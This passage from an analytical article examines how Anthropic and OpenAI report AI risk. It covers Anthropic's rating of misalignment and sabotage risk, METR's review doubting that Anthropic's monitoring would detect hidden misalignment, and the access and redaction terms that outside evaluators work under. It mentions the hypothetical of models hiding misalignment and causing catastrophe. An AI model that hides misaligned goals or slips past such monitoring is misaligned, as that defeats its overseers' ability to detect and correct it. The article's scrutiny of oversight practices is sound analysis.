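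Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that OpenAI's technical document for Astra gave hardly any details of the test for false statements, not even the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside the company could tell whether a change from 4% to 2% was real or due to chance. If the test had 100 questions, the change would be two answers and could easily be chance. If it had 10,000, the change would be 200 answers and almost certainly a real difference.

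### METR's verdict on "low" risk

Anthropic's August report also assessed the risk that its own models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The August report raised the rating from "very low" to "low", though Anthropic thought the evidence could still support the lower rating.

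Like Sherman Kent's colleagues, Anthropic makes its case with graded phrases for likelihood. In the report's headings, it describes one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and Anthropic's existing safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent harm if that misalignment does exist. These distinctions may be finer than the evidence supports, as were those in Kent's first table. An outside reviewer can't test whether a risk is "low" or "very low" without knowing what range of probabilities each term covers.

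Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Their main reason will weaken as models become more capable.

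They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The doubt about detection is the most damaging criticism, because a finding of "low" is weak evidence if the process would probably reach it even when the risk was high. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's process would conclude "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A finding of "low" could still be correct, but it would multiply the odds that the risk really was low by only about 1.2.

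METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the argument, so Anthropic and its critics can both quote the review accurately to support their side. A threshold fixed in advance would make this harder if it covered the quality of the evidence as well as the level of risk. For example, Anthropic could promise to delay a model unless its monitoring caught a stated share of bad actions that an outside team had planted.

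### What outside evaluators may publish

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and their terms let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it completely. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers said they hadn't changed any conclusion during Anthropic's checks. That counts in the company's favour, but readers of a published review can't know whether the company blocked a harsher one.

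Anthropic changed these terms in October, when it began giving six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

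| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do before they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment risk at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Staff interviews and internal data | Redact any non-public information |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Nearly what employees can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
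| Four groups inside OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

On paper, METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than the four groups have at OpenAI, because it has broader access and Anthropic has ruled out a veto. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators also publish independently, and a request for delay is weaker than a veto. But AI companies release new models so often that a warning delayed by two months may concern a model that most customers have already stopped using.

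A company's right to redact a report can matter more than a right to veto it. METR could publish the main conclusions of its study of research speed, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is plausible, since a description of how to double the speed of AI research would be useful to every competitor. But readers still get METR's judgement with much less evidence than they would need to check it.

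METR had also secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore at least see where they have to rely on trust. That trust is more reasonable because METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, apart from free use of its models.

Evaluators with this kind of access could also make it practical to pre-register secret tests. Before testing its next model, Anthropic or OpenAI could give METR a dated copy of the tasks, the number of attempts, the pass mark, the analysis and the planned response. METR could later report whether the company had followed each part of this plan, without publishing the test questions.
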